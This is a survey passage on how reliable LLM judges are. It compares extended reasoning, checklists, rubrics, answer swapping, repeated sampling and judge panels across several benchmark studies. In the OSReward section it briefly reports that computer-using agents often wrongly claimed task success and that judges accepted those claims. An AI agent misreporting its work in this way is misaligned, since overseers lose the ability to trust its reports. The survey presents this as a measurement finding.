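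More consistent scores don't prove better judgment. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) rated dialogues with several versions of a prompt. Detailed instructions made the scores vary much less between versions, and chain-of-thought reduced the variation further, but the judges became only slightly better at distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

The cause of RubricEval's large gains is therefore still uncertain. A direct test would have the same judges check single criteria and compare whole answers, both with and without chain-of-thought. It would use instructions whose constraints a program can verify, so that the labels don't depend on any model's reasoning.

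## Experiments that switch extended reasoning on and off

A model learns extended reasoning in training, whereas a chain-of-thought prompt simply asks it for a short explanation. Developers reward the model for solving problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. It learns to work through a problem at length before answering, and can start again when it notices a mistake. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training usually doesn't include judging, so the skill might not carry over to judges.

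### What the switch controls

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is a poor way to measure the benefit of extended reasoning. On IF-RewardBench, where Wen and colleagues test how well judges rank answers by instruction following, QwQ-32B, which always reasons at length, scores 0.356, and Qwen-2.5-72B, which doesn't, scores 0.181. The two models also differ in size and training, so the gap of 0.175 may partly reflect those differences. The hybrid model Qwen-3-32B can work with or without extended reasoning using the same weights. When Wen and colleagues switched its reasoning off, its score fell by only 0.032.

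Switching extended reasoning on can change other settings too. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, uses three settings: a one-word verdict within 10 tokens, prompted step-by-step reasoning within 8,192 tokens, and built-in extended reasoning with the same limit. In the first two, the model always picks the most likely next token. With extended reasoning it samples at random, so some verdicts could change because of the sampling alone.

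Studies also differ in what the judge does when extended reasoning is off. Zhang and colleagues prompt the judge for an explanation in both modes, so their results show what extended reasoning adds to chain-of-thought rather than to an immediate verdict.

Many recent models have several effort levels instead of an on/off switch, and the levels aren't comparable between companies. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the default effort level was medium for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash but high on DeepSeek's own service.

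### Checking listed constraints

IF-RewardBench directly tests adherence to stated criteria, called constraints. Its 842 instructions have an average of 5.4 constraints each and include single requests, longer conversations and conversations governed by a system prompt. One model wrote all the answers to each instruction, about seven on average, which limits differences in style. Scripts checked some constraints. For the rest, two people judged each answer independently, and an inspector resolved their disagreements.

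The benchmark ranks one answer above another only if the first meets every constraint the second meets and at least one more. If answer A meets the constraints on length, tone and format, and answer B meets only those on length and tone, A ranks above B. If answer C meets only the constraint on format, the benchmark doesn't rank B against C, because that would require weighing one constraint against another.

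Annotators then removed ambiguous pairs, including those where the lower-ranked answer had better style or writing. The benchmark therefore tests whether a judge detects violations, but not whether it still picks the right answer when the other is more polished.

Wen and colleagues tested two hybrid models in two formats. In one, the judge receives a checklist of the constraints and gives a verdict on each, and the share of constraints an answer meets determines its rank. In the other, the judge compares answers in pairs without a checklist, and each answer's wins and losses determine its rank. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the judge's rankings and the correct ones.

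| Setting | Qwen-3-32B, checklist | Qwen-3-32B, no checklist | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning off | 0.253 | 0.106 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Extended reasoning on | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| On, majority of 3 verdicts | 0.298 | 0.147 | 0.460 | 0.297 |
| On, majority of 5 | 0.296 | 0.165 | 0.484 | 0.302 |
| On, majority of 7 | 0.298 | 0.163 | 0.484 | 0.304 |
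| On, majority of 9 | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.480 | 0.293 |

Extended reasoning helps in all four columns, and Wen and colleagues conclude that it is critical for judging, but only GLM-4.6's gain with a checklist (0.138) is large. The other three gains, from 0.017 to 0.032, could each be due to chance. The paper gives no margins of error, but if the correlations for individual instructions have a standard deviation of about 0.6, the standard error of the average is 0.6 / √842, or about 0.02.

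The checklist matters at least as much as extended reasoning. GLM-4.6 scores 0.284 with only the checklist, slightly more than the 0.270 it gets with only reasoning. Qwen-3-32B scores 0.253 with only the checklist and 0.129 with only reasoning. The checklist format also replaces pairwise comparison with separate verdicts, so the list may not account for the whole difference. GLM-4.6 does much better with both than with either one, perhaps because the checklist gives it specific items to verify as it reasons. Qwen-3-32B shows little added benefit from combining them.

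With a checklist, GLM-4.6 gains up to 0.062 from majority voting. Wen and colleagues report that the gain levels off at seven verdicts, but five give nearly all of it. Without a checklist, voting adds more than extended reasoning did for either model, though five verdicts cost about five times as much as one.

Switching on extended reasoning added only 0.6 points on average for legal answers in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, so GLM-4.6's large gain is not typical even of specialized tasks with detailed labels.

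### Criteria that conflict

*Multi-Crit* also tests whether judges follow stated criteria, using pairs of answers about images. Most pairs involve a trade-off between criteria. For example, one description of a photograph might cover more of the scene but include an object that isn't there. A judge that follows the criteria should prefer that description on completeness but not on factual accuracy.

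The main measure is the share of pairs on which the judge gets every criterion right. A high score is hard to reach because the open-ended pairs have about 3.3 criteria each. A judge that was right on 70% of criteria, with independent errors, would get them all right on only about 30% of pairs. The best judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, scored 32.8% on open-ended tasks and 53.2% on reasoning tasks.

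The researchers tested whether more computation helps by asking each judge several times and taking the majority verdict on each criterion. They didn't vary how long a judge reasoned. Voting raised o4-mini's scores to 37.1% and 57.9%, but those gains amount to only 13 more pairs out of 299 and 6 more out of 126. GPT-4o gained similarly, while the other judges showed no consistent trend.

Training models to reason may make them worse at recognizing trade-offs between criteria. In a separate comparison, three models derived from Qwen2.5-VL-7B had become better at general reasoning tasks but were worse than the original at recognizing these trade-offs. Their training rewarded a single correct answer, which may have made them more inclined to favor one response on every criterion. The derived models have different weights from the original, so the comparison doesn't show that switching on extended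 reasoning in a hybrid model would have the same effect.

### Extended reasoning and other prompting strategies

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared extended reasoning with several other ways to improve a judge. The judges were three small hybrid models, Qwen 3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, tested on RewardBench. Each model judged every pair in both orders.

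The alternatives, all with extended reasoning off, were three to seven worked examples, a rubric, a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a combination of three verdicts. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent, with an unweighted mean over the four categories. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations relative to the plain prompt.

| Strategy | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Mean | Computation |
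|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Three verdicts | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Extended reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Extended reasoning adds 10.5 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a reference answer. The two smaller models also gain about 10 points on average from extended reasoning. It needs less than a quarter of the computation of seven worked examples. The computation figure for the reference answer presumably covers only the judge's own work, since Claude is a much larger model.

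RewardBench mostly records which answer is better overall, and the plain prompt doesn't state a specific criterion for each pair. Much of the average gain comes from the reasoning category, which contains mathematics and code. A judge can do well there by checking whether a solution is correct.

The hard chat pairs are more relevant to adherence because some of them come from LLMBar. Extended reasoning raised accuracy on these pairs by 18.7 points for the largest model, 13.5 for the middle one and only 2.1 for the smallest, which still did worse than guessing. A judge evidently needs some ability before extended reasoning can help it. For the largest model, reasoning corrected 22.5% of the verdicts on these pairs and changed 4.0% from right to wrong.

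Safety is the main exception. The largest model scored 95.3% with the rubric and 87.7% with extended reasoning, while the middle model scored 84.5% and 71.7%. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and the safety rubrics explain what counts as a proper refusal and warn against rejecting harmless requests. A judge can't work out such a policy by thinking longer, because reasonable policies differ.

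Jayarao and colleagues write that the rubric was better for safety at every model size, but it lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%. The published results also don't include a judge with both a rubric and extended reasoning, the combination that matters most for following stated criteria. GLM-4.6's result with a checklist suggests this combination could work well.

Extended reasoning also helps in languages other than English. On a sample of RewardBench translated into 23 languages, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%. Accuracy on ordinary chat had little room to improve and stayed at about 94%.

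### Bias tests

Jayarao and colleagues also altered pairs in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict and checked how often the 4-billion-parameter model's verdict stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of unchanged verdicts, averaged over the categories.

| Alteration | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Stating that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
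| Attributing an answer to a named system or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Attributing an answer to a member of a demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Making the worse answer longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

The judge is more consistent with extended reasoning in every row, though not in every category. On the hard chat pairs, naming the source of an answer changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning on than off.

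Some of the added consistency probably comes from the judge getting more answers right. In the reasoning category, positional agreement rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, close to the rise in accuracy from 77.1% to 96.1%. A judge that has worked out the solution has little need to rely on the order of the answers. The results don't show that it would be as resistant to order effects when it can't check which answer is right.

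Length remained the strongest influence. With extended reasoning, a longer version of the worse answer still changed about one verdict in six.

### Where extended reasoning is redundant or harmful

Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. These benchmarks mainly test correctness and overall preference. Extended reasoning helped mostly in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

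Three of their published cases illustrate the difference. In the first, the task was to count how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The total is 8, because seven of those numbers are multiples of 7 and 49 contributes a second factor. Without extended reasoning, the judge chose a wrong solution because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, it did the calculation, found the missing factor and chose the correct solution.

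In the second case, one answer attributed the red color of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge was right with and without extended reasoning, so the extra reasoning was unnecessary.

The third case was a medical multiple-choice question in which one option concerned testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The judge chose correctly without extended reasoning, but with it, the judge decided that the tuning fork option was the main point of the question and chose the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to irrelevant considerations. However, the correct verdict was lucky, because the judge had accepted three options as correct and preferred the response partly for its detailed analysis. The case therefore doesn't show extended reasoning spoiling a sound judgment.

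In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, turning on extended reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. The number of tokens rose by a factor of 19 for the smallest judge and about 6 for the others. Jayarao and colleagues' much lower factor of 1.8 counts all the computation, including reading the prompt, which takes the same amount in both modes. For users who pay mainly for output tokens, the increase in cost should be closer to Zhang and colleagues' figures.

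### Choosing when to reason

Extended reasoning helps only on some pairs, so using it only on those could save money. Zhang and colleagues first asked the judge whether each pair needed extended reasoning. It answered yes more than 99% of the time at every model size, so this saved almost nothing.

They then trained a router, a small separate network, to make the choice from a numerical representation of the instruction and the two answers. It was trained to maximize the share of correct verdicts while keeping the average cost within a set budget, such as three times the cost of judging without extended reasoning.

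A router can fail when new pairs differ from its training data, so the method gives more weight to the examples it handles badly. An example's weight is proportional to

exp((r̄ − r) / τ)

where r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average of r over the current batch, and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. With τ = 1, the setting in the main tests, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a correct one.

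In one test, the router chose between Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it trained for extended reasoning. Always using the reasoning version gave 79.9% accuracy at 4.1 times the baseline compute. The router reached 80.9% at 2.9 times the baseline, while choosing at random gave 76.1% at 3.2 times. The router can beat constant reasoning because it skips reasoning on some of the pairs where reasoning lowers accuracy. However, it needs thousands of labeled pairs for training, and the researchers didn't test how well it follows criteria that change from task to task.

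### Stronger judges and higher effort

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,019 records of AI agents using computers and phones. The judge sees the last five screenshots and a log of the agent's thoughts and actions, and decides whether the agent completed its task. Human labelers judged task success under a few rules that also appear in the judge's prompt, such as the rule that an agent must get facts from the screen and not from memory.

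The researchers compared two settings of each of four models. The table shows the gain in percentage points, calculated where necessary on only the items that the model judged in both settings.

| Base model | Lower setting | Higher setting | Accuracy, lower setting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | 77.1 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | 85.8 | 0.89 |
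| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Extra high | Maximum | 87.7 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Extra high | Maximum | 89.5 | 0.39 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps less as judges get stronger. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the size of the change in reasoning also differed between models. The two Qwen models went from no extended reasoning to some, while the Claude models started near their highest setting. A small gain from that last step is weak evidence of how much Claude would lose without any reasoning.

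The smaller gains may also be due to chance. Running the same judge twice with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. If two settings differ on 6% of the 1,019 items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.06 / 1,019), or 0.8 points. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 89.5% at high and 90.4% at extra high, about 14 more correct verdicts in total.

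Removing the log of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered the judge's accuracy by 7.2 points on average, a larger effect than that of changing the reasoning effort. But the log can also mislead the judge. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an incomplete task, often after the agent had wrongly reported success. Reasoning longer about the same log may not solve that problem.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) also finds that the benefit of reasoning effort varies between models. The judge receives an Olympiad problem, a correct solution and a proof to grade, and is scored on how often its pass or fail verdict matches a human grader's. This tests correctness, although the prompt includes a short scoring rubric.

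On an exploratory sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with human graders rose from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at the highest setting. A judge that marked every proof as failing would have agreed with the graders 68.5% of the time, so GPT-OSS-120B at minimal effort was only 3.5 percentage points better than that baseline.

On a different sample of 200 proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the graders 84% of the time at both its default and its high setting. High effort increased its reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof and its total cost from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, five for the better and five for the worse. The fourfold increase in reasoning therefore brought no measurable improvement, with a standard error of roughly two points. Gemini may still benefit from reasoning, since, like Claude in *OSReward*, it was already reasoning at length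 by default.

High reasoning effort can make a cheap model competitive. At its highest setting, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% agreement over four runs on the second sample, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 85.5% in a single run. Grading the sample once cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer judges that assess individual steps of computer-using agents. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the mid-sized Terra at maximum effort slightly outperformed the larger Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less. Higher effort generally improved the judges, but some did better with no extended reasoning than with a little. The researchers suggest a low setting may cut the reasoning off too early.

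More reasoning effort also made Terra and Sol worse on one criterion, whether a subgoal that the agent set itself was feasible. They began to overestimate what was possible. A higher average score can therefore hide a decline on the criterion a particular user cares about.

Extra reasoning raises the total cost by a smaller percentage when the judge's input is long. For one judge in *OSWorld-Pro*, going from low to medium effort increased the output by about a third, from 2,706 to 3,631 tokens, but the total cost rose by only 3% because the judge also read about 145,000 tokens of input. In proof grading, where the input is short, Gemini's extra reasoning quadrupled the total cost.

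Reasoning effort may not matter at all on easier material. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam-question test compared low and medium effort. Verdicts were unanimous on more than 70% of the items, so low effort would have been enough for those items with any of the models.

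## Swapping positions and repeating the judgment

Researchers can collect several verdicts from a judge and combine them, instead of making it reason longer before one verdict. Swapping the two answers between requests is meant to correct position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Repeating the same request is meant to average out random variation. Neither method gives the judge new information about the criteria.

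### Position bias

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that the order of the answers can change an LLM judge's result. Judges scored answers by two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, to 80 questions, with a prompt that told them not to let the order affect their judgment. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. The result changed with the order on 66 of the 80 questions. GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer instead, and its result changed on 37 questions. When Vicuna faced the much weaker Alpaca-13B, GPT-4's result changed on only 4 questions, so order mattered more when the answers were closer in quality.

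Some apparent position bias comes from the answers' labels. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75.0% of the pairs. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, that share fell to 11.2%, because Claude-v1 tended to prefer whichever answer was called "Assistant A".

Newer judges still show position bias. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from The Guardian. The longer summary had won 74% of the time in a preliminary test, so the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length. The judges had to pick the better summary in each pair twice, once in each order. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which a judge picked the same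 position both times, both when the article came before the summaries and when it came after.

| Base model | Article before: first both times | Article before: second both times | Article after: first both times | Article after: second both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
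| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

Between 24% and 53% of verdicts changed when the order was swapped. Random variation can also cause such changes, but it would favor both positions equally. GPT-OSS-120B's results with the article last look like random variation, while DeepSeek-V3.1's results with the article first are almost entirely position bias.

The direction of a judge's bias can depend on where the article is placed. Three judges, including DeepSeek-V3.1, reversed their bias when the article moved. In seven of the eight cases, the judge favored the summary next to the article.

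The size of the bias also differs greatly between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries from SummEval, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the summary shown second in both orders 794 times and the one shown first in both orders once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models and extended reasoning greatly reduce position bias. It did not specifically test judges, but its result fits the higher positional agreement that Jayarao and colleagues measured with extended reasoning.

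### What to do with two verdicts

Take the LLMBar pair about Catalonia, in which the short answer correctly names the independence referendum and the long one never mentions it. Suppose a judge gives these scores:

| Order | Short answer | Long answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer first | 7 | 6 | Short |
| Long answer first | 5 | 8 | Long |

Each answer scores two points more when it comes first. There are several ways to combine the results:

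- Averaging the scores gives the short answer 6 and the long one 7, so the long answer wins. The two-point advantage for coming first cancels out, but the judge's preference for the longer answer remains. If the judge only names a winner, averaging gives each answer half a win.
- Calling a tie when the verdicts conflict is the cautious option that Zheng and colleagues used. Neither answer wins here.
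- Swap-and-synthesize, introduced by Zeng and colleagues, has the judge write a rationale and a verdict for each order. If the verdicts conflict, another request presents the rationales as a debate between two assistants and asks for a final decision. One rationale might say that the short answer names the event, and the other that the long answer gives more context. The judge can now choose correctly, but it can also choose the long answer again.
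- A person can decide the pairs on which the judge contradicts itself.

Judging each pair once, in a random order, takes fewer judgments than swapping positions and repeating. Zheng and colleagues note that this works when there are many pairs, because position bias then favors both chatbots equally often. It doesn't make any individual verdict more reliable, so it suits ranking chatbots better than producing rewards for training.

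Averaging the two verdicts, or calling a tie when they conflict, can't raise accuracy as LLMBar and *ReIFE* measure it, because a pair with conflicting verdicts already counts as half right. Only a method that settles the conflict in favor of one response can change the accuracy figure.

Wang and colleagues collected several GPT-4 scores in each order and had people judge the 20% of questions whose results varied most. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, or by 9 questions out of 80. If the people's decisions matched the labels, which came from the same kind of majority vote, GPT-4 had been right on about 7 of the 16 questions given to people and 43 of the other 64. Inconsistency is therefore a useful but imperfect sign that a verdict needs checking.

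### More consistent, but no more accurate

On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, swap-and-synthesize raised GPT-4's positional agreement from 91.0% with the rules alone to 96.0%, while accuracy went from 80.8% to 80.1%. The method starts from two chain-of-thought verdicts, and chain-of-thought had lowered accuracy to 76.6%, so synthesizing the verdicts recovered most of that loss.

The table shows the results of each step separately, in percent. The last column is an estimate of how often the final request settled a conflict correctly. For GPT-4, the chain-of-thought verdicts conflicted on 12.4% of the pairs, and by definition half of those conflicting verdicts were right. Settling the conflicts added 3.5 points to overall accuracy, so accuracy on the conflicting pairs rose from 50% to about 50 + 3.5 / 0.124 = 78%.

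| Base model | Agreement, rules | Agreement, synthesis | Accuracy, rules | Accuracy, chain-of-thought | Accuracy, synthesis | Conflicts settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 80.8 | 76.6 | 80.1 | 78 |
| PaLM 2 | 72.1 | 85.5 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 63.2 | 63 |
| ChatGPT | 61.3 | 80.1 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Falcon | 38.2 | 33.6 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 47.8 | 47 |
| LLaMA-2 | 72.0 | 57.4 | 37.1 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 45 |

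GPT-4 could usually tell which of its own rationales was better, although only about 36 pairs were in conflict. The three weakest judges performed at about chance level. For GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the method mostly reversed the harm caused by chain-of-thought, but it required two or three requests instead of one.

*ReIFE* shows the same gap between consistency and accuracy across 25 base models. Swap-and-synthesize raised average self-agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, from 46.0 to 86.5, by far the highest of the 15 strategies, while accuracy rose from 66.2% to 66.8%. If judges pick each answer about equally often, those alphas mean that they gave the same verdict in both orders on roughly 73% and 93% of pairs. Verdicts therefore became consistent on about a fifth of the pairs, but were right on those pairs only slightly more than half the time.

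The harder LLMBar sets show most clearly that a judge can become more consistent without following the criteria much better. On the pairs with explicit constraints, such as an exact word count, GPT-4's positional agreement rose from 76.4% to 96.6%, but its accuracy rose only from 46.6% to 47.8%. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose from 34.8% to 46.1%, and the share it got wrong in both orders rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. ChatGPT's agreement rose from 61.8% to 89.9%, while its accuracy fell from 28.1% to 18.5%.

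The March 2023 version of ChatGPT did something similar on the base-9 sums. With the rules, it chose almost entirely by position, with 1.9% agreement and 50.9% accuracy. Swap-and-synthesize removed most of this position bias, raising agreement to 88.9%, but accuracy fell to 37.0%. The bias had been masking a worse fault, a preference for the base-10 answer.

### Allowing the judge to call a tie

Forcing a choice between two nearly equal answers may itself cause some position bias, since the judge has little else to go on. Zarei and colleagues therefore offered an "Equal" option. On its own, this option raised the share of pairs with inconsistent results in six of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 27.1% to 39.2% with the article first, because it often called a pair equal in one order and chose a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1's share rose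 from 53.2% to 69.8%, even though it almost never used the option.

The researchers then had judges compare the summaries separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. Adding both the Equal option and a written analysis of each summary reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% relative to judging each criterion with neither addition. That baseline, however, was often less consistent than a plain forced choice of the better summary. When the article came first, for example, GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency fell from 73.8% to 36.0%, but the plain forced choice had given 28.0%. The other seven combinations improved on the plain forced choice.

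With both additions, much of the judges' consistency came from ties. They called the summaries equal in both orders on 51% to 67% of the comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. High consistency therefore doesn't show that a judge is useful, since one that always answered "Equal" would be perfectly consistent. Judges were also less consistent when they had to compare content, with a median inconsistency rate of 42.7% for informativeness compared with 4.0% for fluency. The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the summaries were equal or whether any of the changes made the judges more accurate.

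### What averaging can and cannot remove

Ensembling means asking the same judge several times. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) models each score as the answer's true score plus random noise that averages zero. If one score has noise variance σ², the mean of k independent scores has variance σ²/k.

Suppose a judge scores two answers separately, and its average score for the better one is higher by d. The difference between the two means has variance 2σ²/k, so if the noise is normal, the better answer wins with probability

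Φ(d × √k / (σ × √2))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With d = 0.5 and σ = 1, one score per answer gives Φ(0.35), or 64%. Eight scores per answer give Φ(1), or 84%.

Averaging helps only if the judge favors the right answer on average. If it favors the wrong answer by the same amount, perhaps because it overvalues polish, d is −0.5 and averaging makes it pick the wrong answer more often.

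| Scores per answer | Accuracy if the judge leans the right way | Accuracy if it leans the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 8 | 84% | 16% |
| 32 | 98% | 2% |

In their model, Saha and colleagues assume that the noise is centered on the true score, which rules out the last column. In practice, averaging moves the result toward the judge's average judgment, whether or not that judgment follows the criteria.

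Noise also differs between answers, so giving each the same number of requests can waste some of them. Saha and colleagues always send the next request to the answer with the highest σ²/n, where n is the number of scores it already has. If two answers have noise variances of 4 and 1, this method splits ten requests into eight and two, and both means have a variance of 0.5. With five requests each, the variances would be 0.8 and 0.2. Since σ² is unknown at first, their practical version estimates it from a few initial scores. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, it achieved the same worst-case error with almost half as many requests as the closest practical alternatives.

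Repetition helped little in some tests. In *ReIFE*, a majority vote over nine chain-of-thought verdicts raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 66.2%, the same as the baseline with no reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared repetition with swapping, using six scores in both cases. GPT-4's accuracy was 60.9% with all six scores in one order and 62.5% with three in each order. ChatGPT's was 55.6% and 58.7%. Swapping should do better, because repeating one order can't remove position bias, but the differences amount to one to three questions out of 80.

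Using different models as judges can cancel biases that they don't share, but they share many. If K judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth fewer than five. In *SLMJury*, the best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by just 0.06 points, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge beat its panel.

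### Eight samples and one sentence of criteria

Repetition looks far more useful in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), a workshop paper from the company Composo AI. They used 1,753 questions from *RewardBench 2* (2025), each with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The judge wrote a short explanation and scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. It was counted as right only if the correct answer scored highest, with ties for first place treated as errors.

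The standard prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as factors for the judge to consider. Lail and Markham added one sentence specific to each of the five question categories. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. For precise instruction following, they told it to check every explicit constraint and formatting requirement. They finalized the sentences before collecting any results, so they could not choose whichever wording happened to work best. But using this method in ordinary judging would require first identifying each question's category.

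The table gives accuracy in percent. The cost is for using the sentence and eight samples together, relative to scoring each answer once with GPT-5.4.

| Base model | One sample | One sample, added sentence | Eight samples | Eight samples, added sentence | Cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7 | 74.7 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3 | 74.1 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 5.4 |
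| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8 | not reported | 79.2 | 81.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not reported | not reported | 84.8 | 85.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3 | not reported | 71.4 | not tested | not tested |

For GPT-5.4, the sentence adds 3.0 points, eight samples add 9.8, and both together add 11.9. The margins of error are about 2 points, and the sentence's gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, according to a paired test. Smaller models gain more from repetition, up to 19.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano. Eight samples cost less than eight times as much as one because the estimates include the cost of reading each prompt only once.

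The paper's headline gain of 13.5 points is the difference between Claude Haiku 4.5 using both methods and a single sample from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper gives no single-sample result for Haiku, so some of the gain may come from Haiku being a better judge than Sonnet on this benchmark.

The results by category are less uniform. This table gives the accuracy of the two large models, in percent.

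| Category | GPT-5.4, one sample | With sentence | Eight samples | With sentence | Sonnet 4.6, one sample | With sentence | Eight samples | With sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.4 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 89.1 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Focus | 70.1 | 72.3 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Mathematics | 61.2 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 79.2 | 75.3 | 68.1 | 89.0 | 75.3 |
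| Precise instruction following | 34.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 | 48.8 | 38.1 | 44.5 | 52.9 | 59.6 |
| Safety | 87.3 | 90.6 | 92.1 | 93.2 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 91.9 |

The mathematics sentence does not generalize across providers, although Lail and Markham conclude that the techniques do. It raised GPT-5.4's single-sample accuracy by 12.0 points but lowered Sonnet's by 7.2. With eight samples, Sonnet lost 13.7 points, over three standard errors on these 183 questions. Lail and Markham don't explain why.

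Precise instruction following is the category closest to adherence, and the sentence alone did not help GPT-5.4 there. Its accuracy went from 34.0% to 32.1%, well within the margin of error for 159 questions. The sentence is an instruction to check the constraints, but the question already contains them, and the judge still has to find and test each one. Sonnet gained 6.4 points, which could also be chance. With eight samples, the sentence helped all four judges that received it, by 0.9 to 6.7 points, so it may have a small real effect. Changing the model made a bigger difference. With eight samples and no added sentence, Haiku scored 64.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 44.7%.

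Lail and Markham also tried showing the judge an example answer with its score. A low-quality example raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 73.8% with a single sample, but added only 0.2 points with eight samples. Using a small model first and a larger one for uncertain scores cost more than sampling the small model eight times, and the low-cost version of this approach was no more accurate.

### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

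With one sample, GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of the questions, and every tie was an error. With eight samples, it tied on 4.5%. Whole-number scores make ties common when several answers are good. Suppose a judge scores two answers eight times each, giving answer A three 9s and five 8s, and answer B one 9 and seven 8s. Comparing one randomly chosen score for each answer would produce a tie 59% of the time. Averaging all eight scores gives A 8.375 and B 8.125, so A wins.

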